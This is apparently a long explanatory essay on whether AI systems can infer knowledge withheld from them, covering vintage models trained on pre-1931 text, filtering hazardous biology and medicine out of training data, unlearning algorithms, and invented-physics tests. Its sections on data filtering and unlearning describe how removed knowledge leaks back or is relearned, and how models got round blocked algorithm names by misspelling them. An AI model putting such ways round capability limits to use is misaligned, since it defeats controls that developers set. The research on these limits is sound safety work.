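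The frames could not show that gravity weakens with the square of distance either. When an apple falls one metre, the Earth's pull on it grows by only about three parts in ten million. Relativity has an even smaller effect near the Earth's surface, changing Newton's predictions by something like one part in a billion. That is about a nanometre over a one-metre fall, while a webcam's pixel might cover a millimetre. Astronomers found evidence for relativity in a tiny drift of Mercury's orbit over centuries and in the slight bending of starlight that passes close to the sun.

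titotal had also played a trick on readers. The post showed a picture of an apple and one of some grass and invited them to work out how a superintelligence could get from these to relativity. Both pictures came from computer animations, and the software behind them included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A learner that cannot rule out being shown an animation has to consider any law that a programmer might have written.

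### Whether relativity would be on the list

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he spoke only of considering relativity, and a learner can consider a theory without evidence that it is true. titotal had anticipated this reply, and objected that a monkey with a typewriter could also write down the right equation. The question for titotal is whether the learner gains usable knowledge from the frames.

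Turing's factor principle helps to locate the disagreement in the prior. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict the same pictures at a webcam's precision, so the frames don't change the odds between them. Relativity can be on the list of hypotheses only because of the prior.

A learner that prefers short programs, as Solomonoff induction does, halves a theory's prior probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If relativity takes 20 bits more than Newton's theory, it starts out about a million times less probable. A superintelligence tracking billions of theories might well include it. If relativity takes 1,000 bits more, no physical machine could reach it by listing theories in order of probability.

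Nobody in the debate had measured the difference. One defender argued that Einstein's equations are very short for someone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, and that Newton's look simpler partly because we take flat space for granted. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is much easier to program. The defender objected that a law can be simple to state but hard to simulate. titotal then agreed that relativity might count as simpler for someone who already knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but not for a learner with three pictures.

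Some readers thought that the learner could get this knowledge from the light in the picture. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes around objects. They suggested that the learner might use these fringes to work out a theory of light, and then relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue, and titotal pointed out that nobody can reconstruct a full spectrum from three numbers. A photograph with spectrograph readings would be a much better starting point.

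A theory of gravity alone also can't predict pixels. The learner's program has to describe an apple, a planet and a camera as well, and one reader expected these descriptions to be much longer than the laws of physics. A learner trying to keep the whole program short might choose more complicated laws if they made the picture easier to produce. Another reader thought a megabyte would be enough for the descriptions, and that a few frames might contain that much information. Researchers often do some of this work for their programs. For example, a Cornell University program that found conservation laws in moving equipment received positions and velocities instead of video.

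titotal seems right about what the frames can establish. Yudkowsky's narrower claim may still be true, but only because of the mathematics and the taste for short laws that the superintelligence brings with it. Neither requires any knowledge of people.

### Finding the layout of a message

The people in Yudkowsky's story and the solver of the bismuth file both had to find out how wide a picture was. A stream of bits has no rows until the receiver decides where to break it. Here are the same 20 bits in rows of five and in rows of four:

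```
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 1 0
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 1
0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0 0      1 0 0 0
               0 1 0 0
```

Rows of five make a vertical line, which is simpler to describe than the scattered pattern in rows of four. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (Zenil, Adams and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of search with a program that tries many possible layouts and measures how complex each one is, on the assumption that the sender's layout will be among the simplest. Hutson (2023) explains in *Here’s how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* that the program cuts each layout into small patches and looks them up in a catalogue of what trillions of tiny programs produce. A patch that many of the programs produce counts as simple. The method also measures how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the whole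 layout.

The researchers tested it on the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers in Puerto Rico sent into space in 1974 as 1,679 bits. The astronomers chose that length as a clue to the layout, since it is the product of two primes, 23 and 73. Zenil's program identified 23 as a strong candidate for the width without using the clue. In a larger test with 102 photographs and drawings, the correct dimensions had the lowest complexity score about 80 per cent of the time.

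Transmission errors can hide the right width. In the Arecibo picture, the right width stood out slightly when about 1.5 per cent of the bits were wrong, but not when there were more errors. When the researchers enlarged the picture so that each pixel became a six-by-six square, the method tolerated errors in up to 30 per cent of the bits. They enlarged the 102 test images in the same way. A receiver could not enlarge an incoming picture like this without already knowing its width, so these results apply to a sender who repeats every pixel many times.

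Zenil and colleagues call this "zero-knowledge" communication because the receiver does not know how the sender encoded the message. The receiver must still assume that the sender is not trying to deceive anyone and that the message is not random. The mathematical argument in Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), *Non-Random Data Encodes its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, also applies only to messages that a program can compress.

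People can sometimes find a layout by eye. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a public challenge to decode an invented alien message. In the forum thread *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, one participant advised others to display the ones and zeros in a web browser and change the width of the window. By then, 25 teams had solved the challenge.

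### Structure without meaning

Someone who finds the right layout for a picture may still not know what it shows. The Arecibo message includes rough drawings of a person, a DNA molecule and the telescope. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that these depend on human ways of drawing, and that without human context "their meaning would be essentially impossible to recognise". Hutson notes that a shape in a real alien message might be a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

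The sceptic on LessWrong had made a similar point about files of sensor readings. Suppose a four-byte value changes slowly from one record to the next. A solver can use this pattern to compress the file and perhaps predict the next value. But the value could be a distance, or a temperature that makes sense only with a conversion table for one type of thermometer. It might even be two readings from sensors that measure the same thing.

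More data would sometimes help. If the value rose and fell with the length of the day, a solver who could observe the sun would have a known quantity to compare it with, as the webcam researchers did. A solver can use physics in this way to connect some numbers to the world without knowing anything about who recorded them, but not to work out why someone chose to record them or what a code means if the sender assigned it arbitrarily.

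The artist Daniela de Paulis tried to avoid human conventions in A Sign in Space, a simulated alien message that a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent to Earth in May 2023. Scientific American reports that her team ruled out language and worried even about mathematics, because different societies might represent it differently. According to Slashdot's *'Alien' Signal Decoded*, a father and daughter solved it after a year. The decoded message was a picture of white dots in five clusters, representing five amino acids. Amino acids have the same structure everywhere, so a chemist who had never heard of humans might recognise them too, but could not tell from the dots that they were part of an art project.

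## Language models trained without a subject or a century

The people who decoded those invented alien messages could not forget what they knew about human file formats and photographs. A language model can come closer to lacking such knowledge, because its developers choose everything it is trained on. Some developers have left out all text written after a certain year, and others have left out a single subject, such as medicine. These are the closest tests so far of what an AI would be like if its developers had kept it from learning about humans.

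### A model whose reading stops in 1930

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern language model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned about later events. Researchers who want a cleaner test train a vintage model, a language model that learns only from text published before a chosen year.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a vintage model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computing.

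talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on general knowledge. Some of the questions were about things nobody could have known in 1930, and leaving those out roughly halved the gap. The missing century may not explain the rest either. All of talkie's text came from scanned paper, and machine transcription of old print makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

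Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, compared several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, with two models trained on modern text. They used three multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Choosing how a passage continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
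| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 or earlier | 1.6 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 or earlier | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

talkie scores slightly above GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. These are weak models by current standards, so when a vintage model fails to work something out, that tells us little about what a much more capable system could do with the same text.

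### Python for a reader from 1930

The programming language Python dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn it from examples. They gave each model a few Python functions, then asked it to write a new one. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt worked.

The vintage models did far worse than web-trained models of the same design, which had read code in training, but improved slowly and steadily with more computing. Levine and colleagues plot the scores without exact figures, on a scale that ends at 25 per cent. The vintage models' correct answers were all either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to the examples.

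One of the problems used a Caesar cipher. The prompt contained a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that shifts them back. It copied the line that does the shifting and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the line has only four arithmetic operators, so a model that copied it and changed one at random would soon make the right change. Even a method that works once in 50 tries on average has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100.

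Text from before 1931 contained plenty of arithmetic and the idea of undoing an operation. It could not contain Python's notation, which is an arbitrary convention like the sounds of the Linear B signs, so the model had to learn the notation from the examples. The test therefore gives a little evidence of how well a model can combine old knowledge with a new convention, but it doesn't show that a model could work out the convention by itself.

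### Measuring what a model did not expect

Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable later history was to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how many bits per character the model needed to predict each one, much as Shannon had measured English. An extra tenth of a bit per character adds 10 bits to a 100-character description, which makes it about a thousand times less probable under the model.

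The number of bits rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events. Vintage models again predicted events after their cutoffs less well, while results for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat. The measure can't fully separate unexpected events from unfamiliar words. A sentence about television might score as surprising because of its vocabulary, even if the event was easy to foresee.

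*Chronologic* (2026) tests how well language models represent the past. The model talkie, which was trained only on old text, matched the style of a given decade better than several modern models but less well than OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Training only on old text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one old decade from another. Perhaps it helps to have read later text as well.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a larger talkie, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. It does not seem to have been released. In September *Time Machine Experiments* still called the 13-billion-parameter version one of the largest models of its kind, and the survey of vintage models in *Lüshi-1840* (2026), from October, includes no larger version.

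### The observations behind relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a fairer question than Yudkowsky's about the falling apple, because the model would start with two centuries of physics instead of three frames of video. Michael Hla tried something similar in the project Machina Mirabilis (2026), giving GPT-1900, a model trained on text up to 1900, the observations that led physicists to relativity and quantum theory.

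GPT-1900 was poorly equipped for the task. In Luo, Shinnick and colleagues' comparison, it did no better than guessing on the harder science questions, which are written for schoolchildren. If a model at that level produces a sentence resembling one of Einstein's ideas, it may only have combined familiar phrases. To show that it had found the theory, it would need to derive a consequence that nobody had given it, such as the size of the drift in Mercury's orbit.

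The model also had a lot of help, because someone who knew the answer had chosen the observations. Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift since 1859, and Michelson and Morley had published their failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887. Both results were in print before 1900, but so were many other puzzles that turned out to have dull explanations. If the physics of the time had a thousand unexplained results, choosing the right five would take about 43 bits of information, and a prompt that lists those five supplies all of that information.

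Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of choice as central. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, they argue that AI for physics cannot pose the right questions or invent the principles that guide a new theory. If they are right, a test that supplies the question removes much of the difficulty. A harder test would give the model all the physics journals of 1900 and let it decide what needed explaining.

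### How later knowledge gets in

Any of these results could be wrong if the training data includes later text. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Someone could have guessed part of this in 1930. Roosevelt was already governor of New York and had run for vice-president, so he was a plausible future president. But talkie also named the National Recovery Act of 1933, and nobody could have deduced the title of a law that Congress had not yet written. Its information was patchy, as one would expect if it came from a few stray documents. For example, it dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, two years too late.

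Later knowledge can enter the training text when a library catalogues a modern document under the wrong date, or when an old book has a recent introduction or footnotes. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues also had to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. A vintage model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 learned to write "Digitized by Google". Modern AI systems transcribe old pages better than earlier software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.

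More modern material can get in when developers teach a finished model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's replies and chat with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern chatbot. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. They accepted a training answer only if its words came from a source passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But they still used a modern model to write some questions and rate the answers.

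A developer who tried to keep knowledge of people out of an AI could have the same problem. If the model guessed something correct about human behaviour, it might have worked it out or read it in a document that the filter missed. Such leaks would be harder to recognise than leaks about Roosevelt, which often include titles and dates of laws, because a general fact about people, such as that they get bored, isn't tied to a date.

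### Taking out a subject

Other developers filter by subject instead of by date. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of modern text, after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the main training documents. The models kept their general abilities.

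Measuring the models' knowledge of the missing subject was surprisingly hard. The standard multiple-choice test has four answers to each question, so guessing should get 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. The question-writers evidently put more detail into the correct answers, so a test-taker can beat guessing by exploiting that human habit, without knowing any biology. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

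O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with further training on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. That is about as much text as a couple of thousand books, but only about 0.06 per cent of the original training. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject normally and then had it suppressed. Training on unrelated text from Wikipedia brought back none of the filtered knowledge.

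Supplying the facts in the prompt was much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. They had learned to read and reason about other subjects, and these skills carried over to the missing one. An AI without stored knowledge of people might likewise use a page about them competently, if it could already read.

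### Removing medicine word by word

A filter that drops whole documents loses a lot of harmless text and can miss a medical sentence in an article about farming. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medical knowledge from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them.

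The blank markers worked best. With them, the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When Rathi and Radford dropped whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for its use on larger systems. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and did not do noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine.

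The models could still produce medical words when a question contained them, but almost always misused them. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria" caused by various factors, "such as bacteria, bacteria, bacteria". The model had learned something about which words belong together but nothing about what they refer to, a little like someone who has grouped the signs of an unknown script but cannot read any of them.

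The filtered models could also recognise the limits of their knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, and it distinguished medical from non-medical words almost as well as one trained on an unfiltered model. They could also teach the models to decline medical questions and answer others. But the models were bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, and Rathi and Radford suspect that they only separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without material about humans might similarly detect that part of its data was strange, which could be enough to make a capable system investigate.

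Small filtering mistakes matter a great deal. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When a few Spanish stories got through, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. Rathi and Radford got a similar result by deliberately mislabelling some medical words. They also warn that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples that get through, which would reverse the encouraging trend with size.

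Shilov and colleagues also measured relearning. A model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. When the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it needed 92 million, only 8 per cent more. Knowledge of these neighbouring subjects seems to have helped the 254-million-parameter model relearn biology only a little. A larger model might use such knowledge better.

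### French in English web pages

Rathi and Radford mention an older case of a model gaining abilities that its training data did not seem to contain. It comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text. They then showed the model English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and gave it a new sentence to translate.

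Translating English into French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. This was slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in a dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, better than some systems built to translate without training on paired texts, but far below the best of them at 33.5. The model did better in this direction because it was good at English, which let it turn a rough interpretation of the French into a likely English sentence.

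The model had picked up some French from its training text, rather than working the language out from English. The filter removed French pages but left French phrases inside English ones. Radford and colleagues found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. Many of the phrases came with a translation. For example, one writer quotes *Je ne suis pas un imbecile* and adds "I'm not a fool" in brackets.

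Ten megabytes of French is a tiny share of GPT-2's training text, but it amounts to well over a million words, far more than decipherers have in Linear A. The training text also included phrases with their translations, a kind of evidence that scholars of Linear A lack. The examples in the prompt showed GPT-2 which task to perform, but most of its French must have come from the French that remained in its training text.

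The case is better evidence of how filtering can fail than of a model's ability to infer. To test whether a model can reconstruct French, researchers would also have to remove the quotations, and probably the loanwords and place names. Even then, English would contain many words that came from French after the Norman Conquest.

### What no filter has removed

No published experiment seems to have removed human or social content from a language model's training data. All the models described here learned about people. talkie's training data contains nothing about transistors, but it includes novels, court cases and etiquette manuals, which contain far more about laziness and vanity than Rejewski or Herivel needed. The filtered models were trained on text about almost everything people do.

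Such an experiment seems hard to do with text. O'Brien and colleagues could drop any document with two suspicious terms and lose only about 8 per cent of their data. A similar list for human beings would have to include names, jobs, feelings and most pronouns, so filtering with it would leave very little text. Removing single words instead of whole documents would do no better, because the letter and word frequencies of the remaining text would still reflect how people write. The medical filter has come closest, since it removed much of what the models would have learned about human bodies, but the models still learned about history, law and philosophy.

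## Language models asked to recover a withheld fact or method

Vintage and filtered models show what a model lacks when developers leave material out of its training, but they are less useful for testing whether a model could infer that material from indirect evidence. Researchers have tested this by giving a model clues to a fact without stating it, by making a model unlearn a method and then asking it for one, and by changing the names in problems that a model might otherwise remember. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model.

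### A city known only by its distances

A developer could delete every statement of a dangerous fact from a model's training data but leave indirect evidence for it in other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of whether a model could piece such evidence together, used harmless facts. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on statements about five places with code names such as City 50337. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between one of these places and another city. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. No statement identified City 50337 as Paris.

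A few distances are enough to locate a place. One distance puts the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second circle usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which is right. The researchers made this harder by using only known cities at least 2,000 km away and adding a random error of up to 200 km to each distance. The errors turn each circle into a broad band, but they largely cancel out over many measurements. The training data included distances from each hidden city to 500 known ones, so an ideal solver could have placed it to within roughly 10 km.

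After this training, the researchers asked the model which city the code name stood for. The prompt included none of the distances, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Ten trained copies of GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. The researchers also asked which of five foods people commonly eat in the hidden city. The other four foods came from neighbouring countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. GPT-4 did considerably better.

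The model already knew the locations of the cities used as reference points, such as Sydney. It also knew that a large city called Paris stands at about 49° north and 2° east, and what people eat there. The only missing fact was the link between Paris and a code name, so the task was more like matching an anonymous record to a named one than like rebuilding a lost subject. The instructions also told the model that the codes stood for real cities. A solver that had never heard of any city could in principle have used the distances to arrange all the places correctly on a globe, but it would not have known that one of them was called Paris.

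The model also relied on its expectations about which cities were likely. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Imprecise geometry can't fully explain this mistake, because the model could distinguish London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. It seems to have favoured famous cities so strongly that the evidence did not change its answer. The researchers therefore used only famous cities in the main test, and the 56 per cent figure would presumably have been much lower for small towns.

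### Other hidden facts

Treutlein and colleagues also hid mathematical functions behind meaningless names. After seeing many examples, each with one input and one output, GPT-3.5 could write most of the simple functions as code and work out their inputs from their outputs. It identified "add 883", which it is unlikely to have seen often, but did worse on functions that both multiplied and added. When the researchers gave the functions no names and mixed two of them, the model's descriptions were poor, though better than chance.

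Another test trained models on flips of a biased coin, with one flip in each training example. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. When asked for the bias directly, every model gave 80 per cent as its most likely answer. But models trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that answer a higher probability, and from this difference Treutlein and colleagues could correctly identify which coin 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 had been trained on.

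Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many results of this kind, the further training essentially adds one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, whatever the input. This pushes the model towards a general concept, which helps with the training examples and with any other question that involves the concept, so the model doesn't need to perform a chain of hidden deductions. Training only a steering vector had the same effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies this explanation to models that can describe behaviours trained into them.

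A single fixed push could hardly distinguish five hidden cities, so it is probably not the whole explanation for City 50337. But where the explanation holds, the training mainly selects a concept the model already has, and a model that had never learned about Paris would have no concept of it to select.

A model may fail to connect two pieces of information even when it has both. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed the model conversations in one of these styles, presented as its own, and asked for its name. It often identified itself as Pangolin from the German replies, but mostly failed with the other two. Replies full of words beginning with vowels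 even made it less likely to answer Axolotl.

### Twenty algorithms to reinvent

Nobody could deduce a code name from first principles, but a capable solver might be able to work out a method from the problem it solves. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network. Training new models on data without each algorithm would have cost too much, so the researchers made three existing models unlearn one algorithm at a time. They asked each model about the algorithm, and a separate model rewarded answers that were readable but disclosed nothing about it. After this training, on average, at least 90 per cent of each model's answers to test questions contained no information about the algorithm.

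The researchers then set programming problems that the missing algorithm solves, with time limits intended to rule out slower methods. The model could run its code, and after a failed submission it received comments from a copy of itself. It had 128 attempts at each algorithm at each hint level.

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success before unlearning, no hint | 80.7% | 38.0% | 80.3% |
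| Success after unlearning, no hint | 30.1% | 6.6% | 35.2% |
| After unlearning, hint about the general approach | 38.8% | 13.3% | 40.5% |
| After unlearning, step-by-step hint | 72.5% | 46.6% | 73.2% |
| Algorithms recovered at least once without a hint | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models. The models did best on methods with a simple central idea. For example, all three usually recovered Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum.

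But a short program can be hard to invent. Moore's voting algorithm finds the item that fills more than half of a list. It keeps one candidate and one counter, adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate whenever the counter is at zero. It fits in a few lines, but none of the models found it in 128 attempts without a hint. With step-by-step instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded every time, so it could write the program but had lacked the idea.

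Even the version without hints included useful information. The prompt for Dijkstra's algorithm, for instance, contained an instruction to invent a shortest-path method and specified how fast it had to be. This implied that a solution existed and allowed the model to reject any approach that was too slow. Someone inventing an algorithm for the first time usually has neither piece of information.

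### How much the models had really forgotten

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as approximate upper limits on what these models could invent. Unlearning may stop a model from describing an algorithm but leave much of its knowledge intact. O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, relearned a suppressed subject far more quickly than a subject they had never been taught. In some of the successes, the model may therefore have remembered what unlearning failed to remove. Dijkstra's algorithm is a likely case, because after unlearning, more than a quarter of the answers from two of the models still revealed something about it, and both models recovered it in most of their attempts. A model that had never read about the algorithm would probably have done worse.

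Unlearning can also make recovery rates too low, by damaging abilities that a model needs for invention. Removing one method for reversing a text-compression step cut Gemma-4-12B's score on a mathematics competition from 82 to 46 per cent, so its failure to recover that method is weak evidence that it couldn't have invented it. Most of the other losses were smaller, and the strong results with step-by-step hints show that the models could still program. On balance, the recovery rates are probably too high, but the limit they set is only approximate.

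In a second experiment, the researchers left the models' knowledge intact but prevented them from writing the names of algorithms by blocking the tokens that begin those names. The models tried misspellings such as "Dijsktra", so the researchers blocked those too. Success fell by an average of 23 percentage points. One problem called for the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight that can be cut to split a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved this problem in 70 per cent of its attempts before the names were blocked and in none afterwards.

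A name seems to help a model retrieve a method. But the blocking itself may have caused part of the drop, since it also removed some ordinary tokens and lowered scores on unrelated tests by a few points.

Larger models did clearly better. With names blocked, the model with 4 billion parameters never solved four of the 20 algorithms, and the one with 12 billion never solved two. Two models with 27 and 31 billion parameters solved all 20 at least once, although they had only a quarter as many attempts. Zhao and colleagues did not test unlearning on these larger models or on the strongest ones, so their results are a poor guide to what a much more capable system could reinvent.

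More feedback didn't help the smaller models find new ideas. Without comments on its failures, Qwen3-4B-Thinking tended to write less with each round and then give up. Comments from a copy of itself raised its success rate from 20.5 to 30.1 per cent, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6 per cent, but it recovered ten algorithms in each condition. Success seems to have depended heavily on the approach it happened to start with, so restarting many times may be more useful than revising one attempt for longer.

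### Discoveries with the names changed

A model can appear to make a scientific judgement when it is only recalling who turned out to be right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026), a study of how to test automated discovery, includes a small experiment that separates the two. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing description of the world. The pairs came from five episodes, of which three were from the history of science and two were invented. The researchers presented each episode with its original names, with every name changed, and with the statistics removed as well.

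| Episode | Real names | Names changed | Names changed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust, to explain faint supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

With the names changed, the model did no better overall than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and it would have done worse without the relativity episode. That episode was still recognisable because it contained the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which anyone who has studied relativity will recognise whatever letters are used. The researchers had removed the names but left a formula that identified the episode, as the Massachusetts agency removed the governor's name but kept his date of birth.

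The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as if it were recalling rather than judging. This fits the quasicrystal result very well. It fits the invented episodes less well, because the model could not have remembered how they ended, yet its score still fell from 83 to 25 per cent. The model may also have used the names to work out what sort of thing each quantity was, which it would need to know to judge any explanation, old or new. With only five episodes and twelve repeats of each, the experiment can't measure how much of the drop came from each cause.

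### Physics that never existed

Inventing physical laws avoids the problem of remembered answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three imaginary or outdated worlds described in everyday language. The models had to work out each world's rules from 10 to 12 observations, restate them precisely and use them to predict new situations. They were not allowed to use words such as "force" or "energy". Each model had five trials in each world, and failing any stage meant failing the trial.

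In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv). A block moves at full speed as soon as somebody pulls it and stops as soon as the pull ends. The models passed 6 of 15 trials, but their first attempt at the rules was correct in 11. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time and failed three trials because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. In four of its five trials, Gemini reverted to the real law, F = ma, although the observations contradicted it.

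The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The models again passed 6 of 15 trials and kept using ordinary physics in their answers. Some of the marking was severe. Claude failed one trial partly for promising not to "silently import a standard-physics answer", because even mentioning such an answer counted as using it. It failed another for predicting how a feather would fall in a vacuum when it should have rejected the idea of a vacuum, as Aristotle did. It isn't obvious that anyone could have reached that view from a dozen everyday observations.

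In the third world, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1 per cent a second. A spring that swings 10 cm at first swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, and a hot cup cools and a spinning top slows at the same rate. No model passed any trial. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

Most of the errors came from treating energy as the quantity that decays. In real physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing. If its energy fell by 1 per cent a second, its swing would fall by only about half a per cent a second and would still be 6 cm after 100 seconds. The models had identified that this world was different, but their calculations still used real physics. When Zhang asked them to review their own trials that contained an error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time in each world.

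Background knowledge hindered the models here because they fell back on real physics. A learner with no knowledge of real physics would not have done that, but it would have needed another way to learn what a spring is, how to calculate a percentage and what counts as a rule.

### New mathematics

The strongest systems have found new mathematics, even though these experiments might suggest that language models are poor at finding anything they have not read. Zhang mentions a counterexample, announced by OpenAI in May 2026, to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow "blow up". According to Live Science's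 *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents found the Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof.

Nobody had published the answers to these problems, so they could not have been in the training data. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started partly from somebody else's judgement about where to look, though they still had to produce the proof.

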